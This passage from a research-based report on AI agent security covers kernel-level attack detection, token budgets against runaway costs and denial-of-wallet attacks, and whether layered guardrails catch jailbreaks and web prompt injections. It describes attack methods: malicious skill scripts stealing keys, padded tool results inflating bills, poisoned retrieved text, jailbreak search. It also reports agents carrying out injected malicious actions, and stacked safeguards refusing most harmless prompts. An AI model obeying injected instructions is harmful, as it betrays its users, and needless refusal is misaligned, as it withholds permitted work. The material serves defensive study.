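Kernel records can also help detect attacks. Bühler and colleagues ran a coding agent with skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts for a particular kind of task. They added a malicious script to some skills. In their main example, the agent's log contains one command that finished normally, while the kernel record shows the script opening a private key and then contacting an outside server.

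The detector applies fixed rules to the kernel record. The rules flag reading secrets, changing files outside the project folder, running programs from untrusted places or gaining extra privileges, and contacting servers that aren't on a list. The agent carried out the malicious behaviour in 18 of 25 runs with the malicious instruction, and the rules caught 14 of these. They raised no false alarms in the other seven runs or in 25 runs without the instruction.

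All four misses came from the same attack. Its script changed a setting inside the project folder, which would cause harm only if the agent later sent its code to the attacker's address. The change didn't cross any boundary that the rules covered. The test included only one example of each of five attacks, so the 78% detection rate depends heavily on which attacks the researchers picked.

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*. They recorded 4,047 agent sessions in two ways. The application record contained the user's prompt, the list of tools and the agent's transcript, and the kernel record covered the programs that the agent's tools ran. They then gave ten detectors the application record, the kernel record or both.

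On familiar kinds of attack, all ten detectors did best with both records. When the researchers left a family of attacks out of training and tested on it, seven still did best with both. One standard classifier had an AUROC of 0.750 with its better single record and 0.850 with both. The best result on unfamiliar attacks, 0.922, came from a small language model that used only the kernel record.

The benefit depended on the attack. The table gives the average AUROC of the ten detectors on familiar attacks.

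| Attack | Application record | Kernel record | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly copying data into a log | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Reading credentials | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.978 |
| Planting a false reference in retrieved text | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Steering the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

Copying data into a log leaves almost no trace in the transcript, so the kernel record helps a great deal. The application record is more useful than the kernel record for a false reference, which affects only text.

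The labels may favour the kernel record somewhat. A session counted as an attack only if a preset sign of the harm appeared in the records, and for 70 of the 141 attack designs that sign appeared only in the kernel record. When the researchers also counted sessions where the agent had used the poisoned material without producing the sign, AUROC fell by at most 0.045, so the labels are probably not the main reason for the result.

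Detectors still need good rules or training. Falco, a widely used tool that checks kernel events on servers, had an AUROC of 0.572 on unfamiliar attacks with its standard rules, barely better than chance. Bühler and colleagues also used Falco, but wrote their own rules for agents. Detectors can also learn patterns that are specific to one harness and unrelated to attacks. When King and colleagues switched to a different agent, one detector's AUROC fell to 0.662, mainly because the detector relied on a count of temporary files that the first agent always created and the second often didn't.

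Some attacks leave no sign in either record, such as when a tool returns false information. King and colleagues also scored each session only after it had ended, so a detector used this way could flag a stolen payment only after the money was gone.

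## Do budgets stop the loss in time?

A budget can also stop an agent too late. If the harness adds up the bill after each call, it detects an overrun only once the company owes the money. The call that pushes spending over the budget tends to be expensive, because an agent's costs grow faster than its number of steps.

### How the bill grows

The harness resends the history at every step, so the provider bills the same text many times. This also happens when the provider stores the history. OpenAI, for example, bills every earlier input token in a stored chain of responses again on each new call.

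Suppose the starting input is P tokens long and each tool result adds T tokens. The first call has P input tokens, the second P + T and the third P + 2T. Over N calls, the total is

N·P + N(N − 1)/2 · T

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, use this formula to study attacks on agents' bills, but it applies equally to honest work. It leaves out the model's own output. With P = 2,000 and T = 5,000:

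- 20 calls use 20 × 2,000 + 190 × 5,000 = 990,000 input tokens.
- 40 calls use 40 × 2,000 + 780 × 5,000 = 3,980,000 input tokens.

Doubling the number of calls quadruples the total bill. A cap that stops a runaway agent halfway, before the last 20 calls, therefore saves three-quarters of it.

Caching lowers the cost but doesn't stop it from growing faster than the number of calls. *Token Budgets* puts Anthropic's price for cached input at a tenth of the normal price. If every repeated token came from the cache at that rate, doubling the calls from 20 to 40 would still roughly triple the cost, from the equivalent of 186,300 tokens at the normal price to 575,300.

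The formula also shows why an oversized result adds more to the bill the earlier it arrives in a task. If the accounts-payable agent reads an email with 10,000 tokens of padding at call 3 of 40, the provider bills that padding 37 times, or 370,000 tokens. If the agent read the email at call 39, the provider would bill the padding once.

Real agents follow this pattern, but their costs are hard to predict. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on 500 programming tasks. Input made up most of the cost even with caching. A model's most expensive run on a task typically cost about twice as much as its cheapest, and the largest differences were thirtyfold. The models underestimated their own use, and their predictions correlated only weakly or moderately with the real totals (0.39 at best).

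A tight cap is risky because a legitimate run may need twice the tokens of the last one. But the most expensive runs were no more accurate than runs of middling cost. They often reopened and re-edited the same files, so a cap might cut off a lot of wasted work. None of these runs had a cap, though, and a run that a cap interrupts isn't the same as one that finishes cheaply.

### What went wrong in 63 overruns

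In June 2026 Sajjad Khan, an independent researcher, published the catalogue of 63 confirmed overruns in *Token Budgets*. Khan started with popular agent projects on GitHub that had a budget setting or a complaint about runaway costs, then searched their public issue lists for terms such as "infinite loop" and "runaway". Khan kept 110 of the 167 candidates. These include the 63 confirmed overruns, requests for budget features, and cases where maintainers admitted that a feature was missing or broken.

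The catalogue can't show how common overruns are. Khan picked projects partly because they had reported such problems. The catalogue includes no closed products, and there is no count of the agents that ran without trouble. A second search, of 20 projects chosen by popularity alone, found similar reports in 12, which suggests that the problem isn't confined to a few careless teams.

Khan sorted all 110 cases by cause. Retry loops were the most common, with 27 cases, followed by missing or wrong cost figures, with 22. Khan attributed another 13 to inputs that kept growing, 12 to the lack of any overall budget, and 11 to sub-agents that multiplied the spending. A second reviewer agreed only moderately with these labels, partly because many cases had more than one cause, so the counts are rough.

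Most of the losses were probably small for a company. The largest was about $2,150, and one user lost $235 in four days because a fault made Claude Code compact its history repeatedly. Maintainers often fixed a fault within days of a report, but Khan found no case where they prevented the overrun before any user had paid for it.

### Reserving money before the call

Many budget tools check the total after each call. Suppose an agent has a budget of $1.00, has spent $0.90 and makes a call that costs $0.25. The tool lets the call through because there is money left, then finds that the total is $1.15. The alternative is to reserve the money first:

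1. Before the call, the software estimates the most it could cost, from the length of the input and the longest output allowed.
2. It subtracts that amount from the budget. If too little is left, it refuses the call.
3. It makes the call.
4. It replaces the reservation with the actual charge and returns the difference to the budget.

*Token Budgets* compares a reservation system with five other tools on a task that made an agent retry repeatedly, with a cap of two cents. Three of the five were common frameworks that limited the number of steps, and the other two added up costs after each call. All five went over the cap in all 30 runs, while the reservation system never did. The researcher had turned off the model's randomness, so the 30 runs were nearly identical and amount to little more than one observation per tool. A further 160 runs with varying randomness are better evidence. In those,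 the reservation system had no overruns and wrongly refused no calls.

Step limits did worst because they don't track spending. In a related test, one agent spent about 14 times its spending cap without exceeding its step limit. A tool that checks after each call usually overshoots by only one call, but that call can be large. In the 40-call example above, the last call has 197,000 input tokens.

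The reservation doesn't need special software. A four-line counter in Python, using the same estimates, also kept every run under the cap.

Reservation is exact for payments. If the accounts-payable agent has €4,000 left in its weekly budget and proposes to pay €4,200, the payment tool can refuse before any money moves. Model calls are harder to reserve for because nobody knows the length of the answer in advance, and a cautious estimate reserves money the agent doesn't need. Across 5,190 calls, Khan's default estimate averaged 6.2 times the real cost. Asking the provider to count the input tokens first made the estimate almost exact but added about one to two seconds to each call.

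Overestimating costs can block legitimate work. In a live test with 40 small tasks and a cap of five cents, the software allowed 22 tasks and refused 18, although it had spent only 4.04 cents. The remaining 0.96 cents would have covered about five more tasks at their average cost, but the software had to reserve more than that for the next one.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, widen the gap. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* confirms that customers pay for the raw reasoning, though they can't read it through the API. *Token Budgets* estimates that this hidden reasoning can be 5–50 times as long as the visible answer, and warns that a limit on output may not cover it. That warning seems too pessimistic for OpenAI's models, because their output limit covers both the reasoning and the answer, according to guidance quoted in *Limiting maximum number of reasoning tokens*,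 a thread on the company's developer forum.

A developer can reserve enough money to cover that limit, provided the company enforces it. But a limit high enough for hard problems means reserving far too much for easy ones. Khan observed reservations of 12–40 times the real cost on calls with long reasoning. OpenAI also offers a setting for the model's reasoning effort. Lowering it tends to reduce token use, but the setting only guides the model, so it can't replace a hard limit.

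Even a good reservation system relies on the provider to report usage correctly. Khan simulated a provider that reported only half of the real cost, and 666 of 1,000 sessions went over budget, with an average overrun of 14% across all 1,000. When the provider reported a fifth of the cost, every session went over, by 138% on average. Comparing the running total with the actual bill after every three calls reduced that average to 23%. Usage reports have also been wrong in practice, for instance when customers cancelled answers halfway, so a company should regularly compare its own count with the invoice.

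### Several agents and one budget

Agents that share a budget can also exceed it together even when each stays within it. *Global Coherence* (2026) gives an example in which two agents share a budget of 10. Each sees that nothing has been spent and spends 6, so together they spend 12. More careful checking by each agent wouldn't help, because neither knows how much the other is spending.

Khan reproduced this race with three sub-agents that shared a budget of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. Each needed to make a call that cost 23 units. The software checked the budget before each call but recorded the cost afterwards, so all three passed the check before any cost was recorded. Together they spent 69 units in each of 30 runs.

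| Method | Budget | Calls allowed | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter without a lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 |
| Shared counter with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 |
| Separate share for each sub-agent | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Separate share for each sub-agent | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 |

A lock makes the sub-agents take turns, so each one's reservation is recorded before the next one checks the budget. No run with a properly locked counter overspent. Splitting the budget among the sub-agents also prevented overspending, but each share was 20 units and a call was estimated to need 31, so no sub-agent could make its call. A sub-agent also can't borrow another's unused share.

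The fault is easy to miss in testing because it causes an overrun only if the calls together cost more than the budget. The same code would have looked fine with a budget of 69. Khan's own tool uses the programming language Rust, whose compiler rejects code that copies a budget or spends it twice. This protects developers who forget the lock, but most agent software is written in Python, which has no such check.

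### When nobody knows whether a payment went through

A call may also time out without showing whether the reservation should be refunded. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows how a refund can break a budget even when every agent has respected it. Suppose the finance department allows two payments, and the accounts-payable agent allots one each to helpers A and B.

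1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment to the bank, but the reply gets lost.
3. The software decides that A has failed and returns its unused payment to the budget.
4. B receives the refund and makes a second payment.
5. The bank finishes processing A's payment.

The bank has now made three payments on a budget that allowed two. A lock wouldn't have prevented this, because each change to the budget was valid when it happened.

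Zhu and Wang propose keeping the money reserved until there is proof of what happened to the payment. The software can release the money if the bank confirms that the payment didn't go through and can't go through later. Waiting longer doesn't count as proof, so if the bank never answers, the software writes off that part of the budget for good.

This reduces availability somewhat. A slow bank could leave much of a weekly budget frozen while real invoices wait. A helper that loses its connection to the central record can spend only the share it already holds, because otherwise two disconnected helpers could spend the same money. The trade-off seems worthwhile for payments, because a late payment is usually easier to fix than a duplicate one.

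Zhu and Wang proved that their rules preserve the budget and tested them by crashing programs partway through simulated payments, but they did not test them in a working business. The proof also assumes that every payment goes through the gateway that applies the rules, so a script that logs in to the bank directly would bypass this budget too.

### Denial of wallet

In a denial-of-wallet attack, an attacker tries to harm the victim by making it pay for useless work. In the attacks that Zhang and colleagues studied, the attacker only needs to control the results of a tool that the agent already uses, without the victim's password or a stolen key.

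For example, an agent searches a compromised document service for a report. The service returns a plausible page with a lot of extra text and a note that more matches are on page 2. When the agent asks for page 2, the harness sends page 1 to the model again along with page 2. Other versions of the attack start with small pages and send larger ones later, pass the agent between several tools, or ask it to write very long answers.

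The researchers analysed 243 runs on six model families, including some harmless runs for comparison. In the worst attack, the total input reached 14,293 times the input of the first call. That ratio is less alarming than it sounds. The legitimate 40-call task at the start of this section has a ratio of 1,990 because it starts small and runs for a long time.

The cost in dollars is more informative. The 69 attack sessions with a known price cost $0.82 on average and $3.40 at most, while nine harmless sessions averaged about $0.014. At those averages, a company that runs 1,000 sessions a day would pay $820 a day instead of about $14 if every session were attacked. The comparison isn't exact, though, because the harmless sessions had a different task. When Zhang and colleagues matched the tasks and held every session to four turns, two kinds of attack raised the cost by only 19–31% and a third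 hardly raised it. Much of the extra cost therefore seems to come from persuading the agent to take more turns.

The harness applies the defence's four gates before it sends a tool result back to the model. The table shows the middle of three settings.

| Gate | Limit |
|---|---|
| Input size | 20,000 tokens in one turn or 50,000 in a session |
| Growth between calls | 10,000 tokens, or three times the first input if the growth is over 2,000 tokens |
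| Tool use | 5 turns in a row with tools, 3 calls in a turn or 15 calls in total |
| Cost | $0.10 a session |

The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks, and the gates stopped all of them at every setting. Without the growth gate, five of the six kinds of attack ran two to four turns longer and cost 4–15 times as much before another gate stopped them. Recorded attacks can't adapt, so the researchers also designed attacks to stay below the growth limit. The other gates stopped these at a cost of no more than about $0.105 each. Spending can slightly exceed the cost gate's limit because the gate acts only after a call has crossed it. Reserving budget before each call would prevent this.

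The middle setting is too strict for many real tasks. An agent that starts with 2,000 tokens and adds 5,000 with each result reaches 22,000 at its fifth call, so the first gate would stop it there. The researchers tried 60 legitimate workflows of 8–12 steps, and the tool-use gate interrupted all of them. They then changed that gate to act only when the input was also growing unusually fast. The new version interrupted none of the 60, and the gates still stopped all 41 attacks, but the cost gate cut off seven of the workflows.

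Shortening the history reduces the cost directly. Zhang and colleagues compared keeping old tool results in full, deleting them, and replacing them with short summaries of the facts, which the harness produced using fixed rules. Keeping everything cost 21–36% more than either alternative on tasks with bulky results. On 12 tasks that needed information from earlier steps, agents with summaries completed 10 on one provider's model and 11 on another's, while agents with the old results deleted completed two on each. Summaries are clearly the better choice, but someone has to decide in advance which facts to keep. For invoices, these might be the supplier, amount, account and invoice number.

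Few tools come with such limits. The researchers read the code of 95 randomly chosen public repositories for MCP servers and connections, and only 17 had any of the four kinds of safeguard. One of those limited cost, and none had all four. Users of the other 78 may still be protected, because a company can set limits in its own harness. The maintainers of MCP's Python toolkit closed the researchers' report because, they said, the application running the agent should control what goes back to the model.

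### Budgets with room for recovery

Stopping an agent at its limit protects the budget but may waste the work already done. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from November 2026 that lets an interrupted task continue without giving it unlimited new money.

The host, the company's own software around the agent, divides each task into fixed subtasks. Each subtask gets one budget, based on how many tokens earlier harmless runs used. Retrying, restarting or renaming the subtask doesn't renew the budget. For the accounts-payable agent, one subtask might be to pay the paper supplier, and the host would mark it complete only after finding the payment in the ledger. The host then replaces the history of that subtask with a short record, so the agent's input doesn't keep growing throughout the task.

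Every call to a model or tool goes through a gateway in four stages:

1. **Reserve.** The gateway sets aside the most tokens that the call could use.
2. **Dispatch.** It records that it is sending the call, then sends it. If it can't find out what happened, it keeps the reservation and doesn't simply send the call again.
3. **Settle.** It charges the tokens actually used, even if the call failed, and returns the rest.
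4. **Verify.** It checks the result and any side effects before it passes the result to the agent.

If a subtask runs out of tokens or gets stuck in a loop, the host can restart it from the last verified point with tokens from a separate recovery pool. In the tests, this pool held 10% of the total budget and allowed three attempts for the whole task. Nothing can refill it, so an attacker can't keep causing failures to obtain more tokens.

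The researchers tested the system on 127 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, which Sankar and colleagues also used for LeanGuard. The comparison agent had the same list of subtasks but no budgets. The table shows the results for one model, Qwen3.8-Flash, under the strongest version of each attack.

| Attack | Tokens per task without budgets | Tokens saved with budgets | Change in task success |
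|---|---|---|---|
| Up to four blocks of padding that stay in the history | 274,700 | 22.5% | −14 points |
| One enormous tool result | 912,800 | 76.9% | −3 points |
| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 5.1% | +5 points |

The system works very well against a single enormous result but does little about false errors, which add few tokens anyway. Under the heaviest padding, the agent with budgets completed 43% of its tasks, compared with 57% for the agent without them. Without an attack, both completed 76% and used almost the same number of tokens.

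Averaged over all strengths of attack, the agent completed only 21–31% of its tasks with strict budgets alone, depending on the kind of attack. Adding the recovery pool raised this to 55–64%.

These results depend on Chen and colleagues' assumptions that nobody can tamper with the host or bypass the gateway, that the provider enforces its output limit, and that the host can check business records directly. If a call uses more than its reservation, the task ends and the system's guarantee no longer applies. Someone also has to define the subtasks in advance, which works well for invoices but would be difficult for an open-ended research task.

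### Using up the budget on purpose

The main objection to hard budgets is that they let an attacker stop legitimate work. If the accounts-payable agent has one token budget for its Friday run, a single padded email near the start could use it up and leave 29 other suppliers unpaid. The attacker gains no money but may be satisfied with the disruption. Zhang and colleagues accept that a cap can turn an attack that loses the victim money into one that interrupts its service.

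Budgets can also cut off harmless tasks when no attacker is involved. In one test, a fixed cap of $0.10 stopped 9 of 24 such tasks, each with nine of its ten stages complete. The agent had spent nearly all the money without finishing any of those tasks.

One response is to raise the budget as the work advances. Zhang and colleagues raised the cap to $0.13 and then $0.16 once the harness had verified, without relying on the agent's own account, that the agent had reached certain stages. Agents completed 22 of the 24 tasks, compared with 13 under the fixed cap, and the average cost rose from $0.099 to $0.113. However, the larger budget may explain the whole improvement, since nobody tested a fixed cap of $0.16. Checking progress should still help against an attacker who only wants to waste tokens, because an agent that keeps reading padding doesn't complete any stages.

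The recovery pool is another way to address this problem, and the evidence for it is stronger. But the 14-point loss under heavy padding suggests that a determined attacker can exhaust the pool too.

Removing the cap might not get the work done either, because the attack could then run until it reached the organisation's monthly limit. Smaller budgets usually work better. If the finance department handles each invoice in a separate session with its own token budget, the padded email stops only its own invoice. The harness can send that invoice to a clerk and move on to the next one.

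An attacker could still send hundreds of padded emails. Each would use up its own small budget, and together they could exhaust the department's total, so the department would also need to limit how much it spends on email from any one sender and from all unknown senders combined. It could reserve part of the total for registered suppliers so that their invoices still go through during an attack.

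## Do several guardrails together catch what one misses?

Every guardrail so far has let something through. The usual answer is to run several at once, so that an attack that gets past one may be stopped by another. This works less well if they miss the same attacks.

### The advice to add layers

Security engineers call the use of several overlapping controls defence in depth. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the cyber security agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK advise companies to take this approach rather than rely on any single control. An agent combines a model with ordinary software, and a failure in either could compromise the whole system. The agencies therefore want checks wherever information enters or leaves, including on user inputs and tool calls. They also recommend combining different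 kinds of guardrail, such as simple rules, anomaly detection and trained detectors. A second agent should also compare each new task with company policy before work starts, they say.

The best argument for layers is that access rules alone leave a large gap. Infosecurity Magazine's *Turning the OWASP Agentic Top 10 into Operational AI Security* argues that the most damaging cases often involve an agent doing something it had permission to do. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* warns that an agent can be "working as designed" and still take steps that a person would be unlikely to approve. For example, the accounts-payable agent could pay an approved invoice for work that never took place. The payment rule would allow this, but a detector that compares the invoice with the supplier's past bills might flag it.

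The US standards agency is still working on its advice about agents. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* describes planned security guidelines for single agents and for groups of agents, which were still in development in October 2026. (The odd title follows a September 2026 executive order that tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".)

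### The advice to cut authority first

Others would start by reducing what the agent can do. David C argues for this in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the agencies behind the joint guidance. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form. Developers can prevent this by making the database treat everything in the form as data. A language model doesn't separate instructions from data in this way, so detectors and special training can make attacks less likely to succeed but can't rule them out. David C therefore wants designers to focus more on fixed safeguards that limit the system's actions than on keeping malicious text out.

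Using several guardrails can give a company false confidence. After buying three detectors, it may decide that it can safely give its agent full access to the bank account. David C tells customers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and adds that a language model may be the wrong tool if the system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software risks, has moved towards similar advice. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, an article from the security company Mend, reports that the leaders of OWASP's 2026 project open by telling developers to build the system around a model so that nothing important breaks when someone fools it, and to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool. For agents, OWASP has a principle of "least agency", which Aikido, another security company, explains as granting only the autonomy needed for safe, bounded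 tasks. The reason, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers, is that the possible damage from an agent's failure grows with the permissions its user has granted.

David C recommends a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A supplier is allowed to send an invoice but not to order a payment, so an agent that reads suppliers' emails would have no payment tool. The agent could queue each invoice for a clerk to approve, and a separate program that never reads email could pay the approved ones.

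The joint guidance describes a similar scenario. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, then uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, because the logs show a trusted agent doing things it is allowed to do.

The agencies recommend strict limits on privileges as well as layered defenses. They also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which seems to rule out paying suppliers. Few people on either side reject the other's measures, so they mostly disagree about which to work on first. The answer depends on how much protection a second or third guardrail adds.

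### The arithmetic of two layers

Suppose two detectors check every email and either one can block it. An attack gets through only if both miss it. If the detectors miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of attacks, the share that gets past both is

joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the detectors' misses. It is zero if they fail independently and positive if they tend to miss the same attacks.

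If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, both miss only 1% of attacks. With a correlation of 0.6 between their misses, both miss 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 6.4%. Out of 1,000 attack emails, 100 would get past the first detector. The second would stop 90 of those if the misses were independent, but only 36 if they were correlated at 0.6.

When two detectors differ in quality, even a modest correlation between their misses can make the weaker one useless as a backup. If one misses 10% of attacks and the other 40%, a correlation of 0.41 means that the weaker detector misses every attack that the stronger one misses.

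Detectors that work in completely different ways can still tend to miss the same attacks, because some attacks are harder to spot than others. Suppose 90% of attacks are crude, and each of two detectors misses 1% of those. The other 10% are polite, businesslike requests, and each detector misses 91% of them. Each detector then misses 10% of attacks overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, 8.3% of all attacks get past both, which is a correlation of 0.81 between their misses. The worry is realistic, since all three detectors that Biswas tested missed most of the politely worded hijacks. A company in this position would gain little from another detector unless it was much better at catching polite requests.

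Reducing the agent's authority helps however correlated the detectors' misses are. If every successful attack steals the largest payment allowed, lowering that maximum from €50,000 to €5,000 reduces the loss per attack by 90%. Adding a second detector would reduce total losses by as much only if its misses were independent of the first one's. If the correlation were 0.6, it would reduce successful attacks by 36%.

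### Seven safeguards around one model

Advice to add layers often assumes that safeguards that work differently will miss different attacks. In August 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed tested that assumption in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* They used jailbreaks, not attacks on agents, against Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, two small open models from 2023. They tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests, with three separate runs. The results below are for Vicuna, the easier target, unless stated otherwise.

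The stack had seven safeguards:

- A likelihood filter blocks text that the model rates as very improbable, such as a string of random characters.
- A token-anomaly statistic looks for unusual text without using a model.
- Two linear probes use the target model's activations, one from an early layer and one from a middle layer.
- A guard model with 8 billion parameters classifies the prompt and the answer.
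- A refusal-priming prompt gives the model standing instructions that make it readier to refuse.
- A perturbation aggregator makes several copies of the prompt with some characters changed, runs them all and goes with the majority response.

Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions about joint failure that are easy to confuse:

1. If an attacker writes a separate prompt for each safeguard, do the same harmful requests get past both?
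2. If two safeguards receive the same prompt, do they both let it through?
3. If an attacker targets the assembled stack, how often does the attack succeed?

The formula for two layers applies only when both receive the same prompts. Attacking each safeguard separately and comparing the results doesn't give the right correlation, because the attacker uses different prompts each time. Separate tests also can't show how the whole stack holds up against someone who attacks all of it at once, which is mainly what a company needs to know.

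### A baseline for shared failure

Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each safeguard separately and needed a baseline for judging whether attack successes against two safeguards were highly correlated. Some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, so any two attacks will tend to succeed on the same requests, whatever safeguards are in place. To measure this effect, the researchers ran the same attack three times on the unprotected model, with different random choices each time. The correlation between the successes of two runs averaged 0.62. Two safeguards' joint failures can be attributed to a shared weakness only if their correlation exceeds that level.

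No pair of guardrails had a correlation clearly above the baseline. Correlations for the 15 pairs that didn't include the guard model ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. The highest was 0.026 above the baseline, a smaller gap than the differences of up to 0.094 among the three estimates behind the baseline. Adjusting for how easily the unprotected model answered each request removed 71% of the average correlation.

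The safeguards still fail on many of the same requests. If they failed independently, the correlation would be near zero. But the experiment can't show that combining them causes these shared failures. The six pairs that included the guard model had correlations of 0.11 or less, but only because that model blocked so much that there were few failures to compare.

The researchers also tested every safeguard on the same 800 attack prompts. The guard model blocked 786, the middle-layer probe 30 and the token-anomaly statistic 7. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none, so their results had a perfect correlation of 1. Without the block counts, that correlation could be mistaken for a subtle blind spot shared by the two. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend testing the unprotected model on the same prompts, which makes an inactive safeguard easy to identify.

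### How the stack performed

The main attack used a program that recombined stock sentences around each harmful request and kept the most promising versions. In a second group of attacks, a language model rewrote the request after reading the target model's replies. The program tried about 720 versions of each request, and the language model tried about 24. The last column of the table shows how often the target model failed to answer 100 harmless prompts, either because it refused or because a safeguard blocked them.

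| Safeguard | Successful attacks, recombined sentences | Successful attacks, rewritten requests | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% | 20% |
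| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| All seven | 2% | Not reported | 83% |

The guard model alone cut the success rate of recombined-sentence attacks from 74% to 3%, and adding the other six safeguards made no measurable difference. Without the guard model, those six together let through 57% of the attacks, compared with 65% for the best of them alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested four pairs of safeguards, and none did better than its stronger member.

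Separate tests had suggested that the six safeguards would do better together. When the researchers attacked each one separately, only 47% of requests got past all six. On Llama-2, the same method predicted that 1.3% would get through, but the combined safeguards let through 6.3%. The researchers attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, but chance in the attack probably explains much of it. If two runs against the unprotected model each succeeded on 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62, both would succeed on only about 67%. The drop from 74% to 67% would look like the benefit of a second safeguard, even though no safeguards were in place. A company that combines vendors' separate test results in this way could easily overestimate its protection.

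The guard model did much worse against rewritten requests. It let through 19% of these attacks, and only 22% worked on the unprotected model, so it provided hardly any protection. The comparison is slightly biased against the guard, because the attacks on it started from prompts that had already been through a search against the unprotected model. But the drop is hard to dismiss, because this attack succeeded more often against the guard with a thirtieth of the attempts.

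The refusal-priming prompt did nothing against recombined sentences but cut the success of rewritten requests from 22% to 7%. This is the study's best evidence for layers, because each of the two safeguards was useful where the other was weak. But the results for stacked safeguards cover only recombined sentences, so they don't show how well the two would work together against both attacks.

The likelihood filter's results varied even more. It blocked every prompt that ended in a machine-generated string of improbable text, but none of the prompts made from stock sentences or the plain harmful requests. A block rate for a stack of guardrails therefore means little without a description of the attacks used to measure it.

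### Combining detectors for web agents

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence closer to real agents in *WAInjectBench*. They collected attacks on web-browsing agents, including malicious comments, pop-ups and altered images, and tested five text detectors and five image detectors. They then tried combining the detectors, flagging an input either if any detector did or only if a majority did.

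| Method | Attacks caught | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Text, best single detector | 27.7% | 0.1% |
| Text, any of the five | 30.8% | 1.7% |
| Text, majority of the five | 5.9% | 0% |
| Images, best single detector | 38.1% | 0.2% |
| Images, any of the five | 49.8% | 13.8% |
| Images, majority of the five | 1.2% | 0% |

Flagging text when any of the five detectors flagged it caught 31 more of the 991 attacks than the best detector did alone, but raised 43 more false alarms on 2,707 harmless inputs. This would be a poor tradeoff for a mailbox that receives 1,000 emails a day, two of them attacks. At these rates, the four extra detectors would catch one more attack every 16 days and raise about 16 more false alarms every day. On images, combining detectors helped more, catching 235 more of the 2,022 attacks, but false alarms also rose sharply.

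Majority voting eliminated the false alarms but left almost no protection. Two of the text detectors caught no attacks, so the vote caught an attack only when the other three all flagged it. Voting might work better among detectors of similar quality, but here the best detector alone was far more useful than the vote.

Adding text detectors helped little with the attacks that the best one missed. All five together caught 1.4% of the text in malicious pop-ups, and none of the hidden web page text that omitted explicit instructions. But the image detectors caught 85% of screenshots containing the pop-ups, because a pop-up changes how a page looks even when its wording seems harmless. Combining guardrails seems to help most when they use different evidence. King and colleagues got a similar result when they gave detectors both application and kernel records.

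Two guardrails shown as separate layers in a product diagram may also depend on the same tool call passing through them, so the second may add no coverage. In guardscope's tests, for example, adding a gateway to a harness's own permissions covered no further actions.

The detectors in *WAInjectBench* are mostly small or old, and the best used GPT-4o, so newer ones might catch more. But the researchers made few attempts to adapt attacks to the detectors. When they rewrote one set of malicious comments so that they contained no explicit instructions, the best text detector's catch rate fell from 70% to 36%.

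### The cost in false refusals

If any layer can block an input, each new layer adds its own false alarms. Two detectors that each flag 1% of harmless emails will together flag up to 2%. The total is lower if they flag some of the same emails, so overlap between detectors reduces false alarms as well as protection. In *WAInjectBench*, the detectors overlapped little, and their combined false-positive rate on text was nearly the sum of their separate rates.

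The problem of false alarms grows when an agent has to read several pieces of text for one task. The benchmark's pages of comments contained 6.7 pieces of text on average. The five text detectors together flagged 2.48% of harmless pieces, and Liu and colleagues estimate that this would affect about 15.5% of harmless pages, assuming the errors are independent. The best detector alone would affect about 1.7%.

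Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards refused more harmless prompts together than separate tests had suggested. When the researchers tested each safeguard alone, 60 of the 100 harmless prompts drew a refusal from at least one. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. Some of the safeguards change the prompt or the instructions around it, so a model may answer a prompt after either change alone but refuse it after both. For instance, a model instructed to be cautious may refuse a question once the aggregator has scrambled some of its letters.

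These prompts were deliberately similar to harmful ones, so ordinary business messages should be refused much less often. The guard model alone refused 26% of the harmless prompts. Adding the other six safeguards raised that to 83% but reduced successful attacks by less than one percentage point.

If false refusals often leave suppliers unpaid, the finance department will probably loosen the thresholds or switch off a layer. The department can avoid some of this trouble by testing the whole stack on last month's genuine invoices before launch, because the sum of the products' advertised false-positive rates could greatly underestimate how many invoices the stack will wrongly refuse.

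### The cost in time

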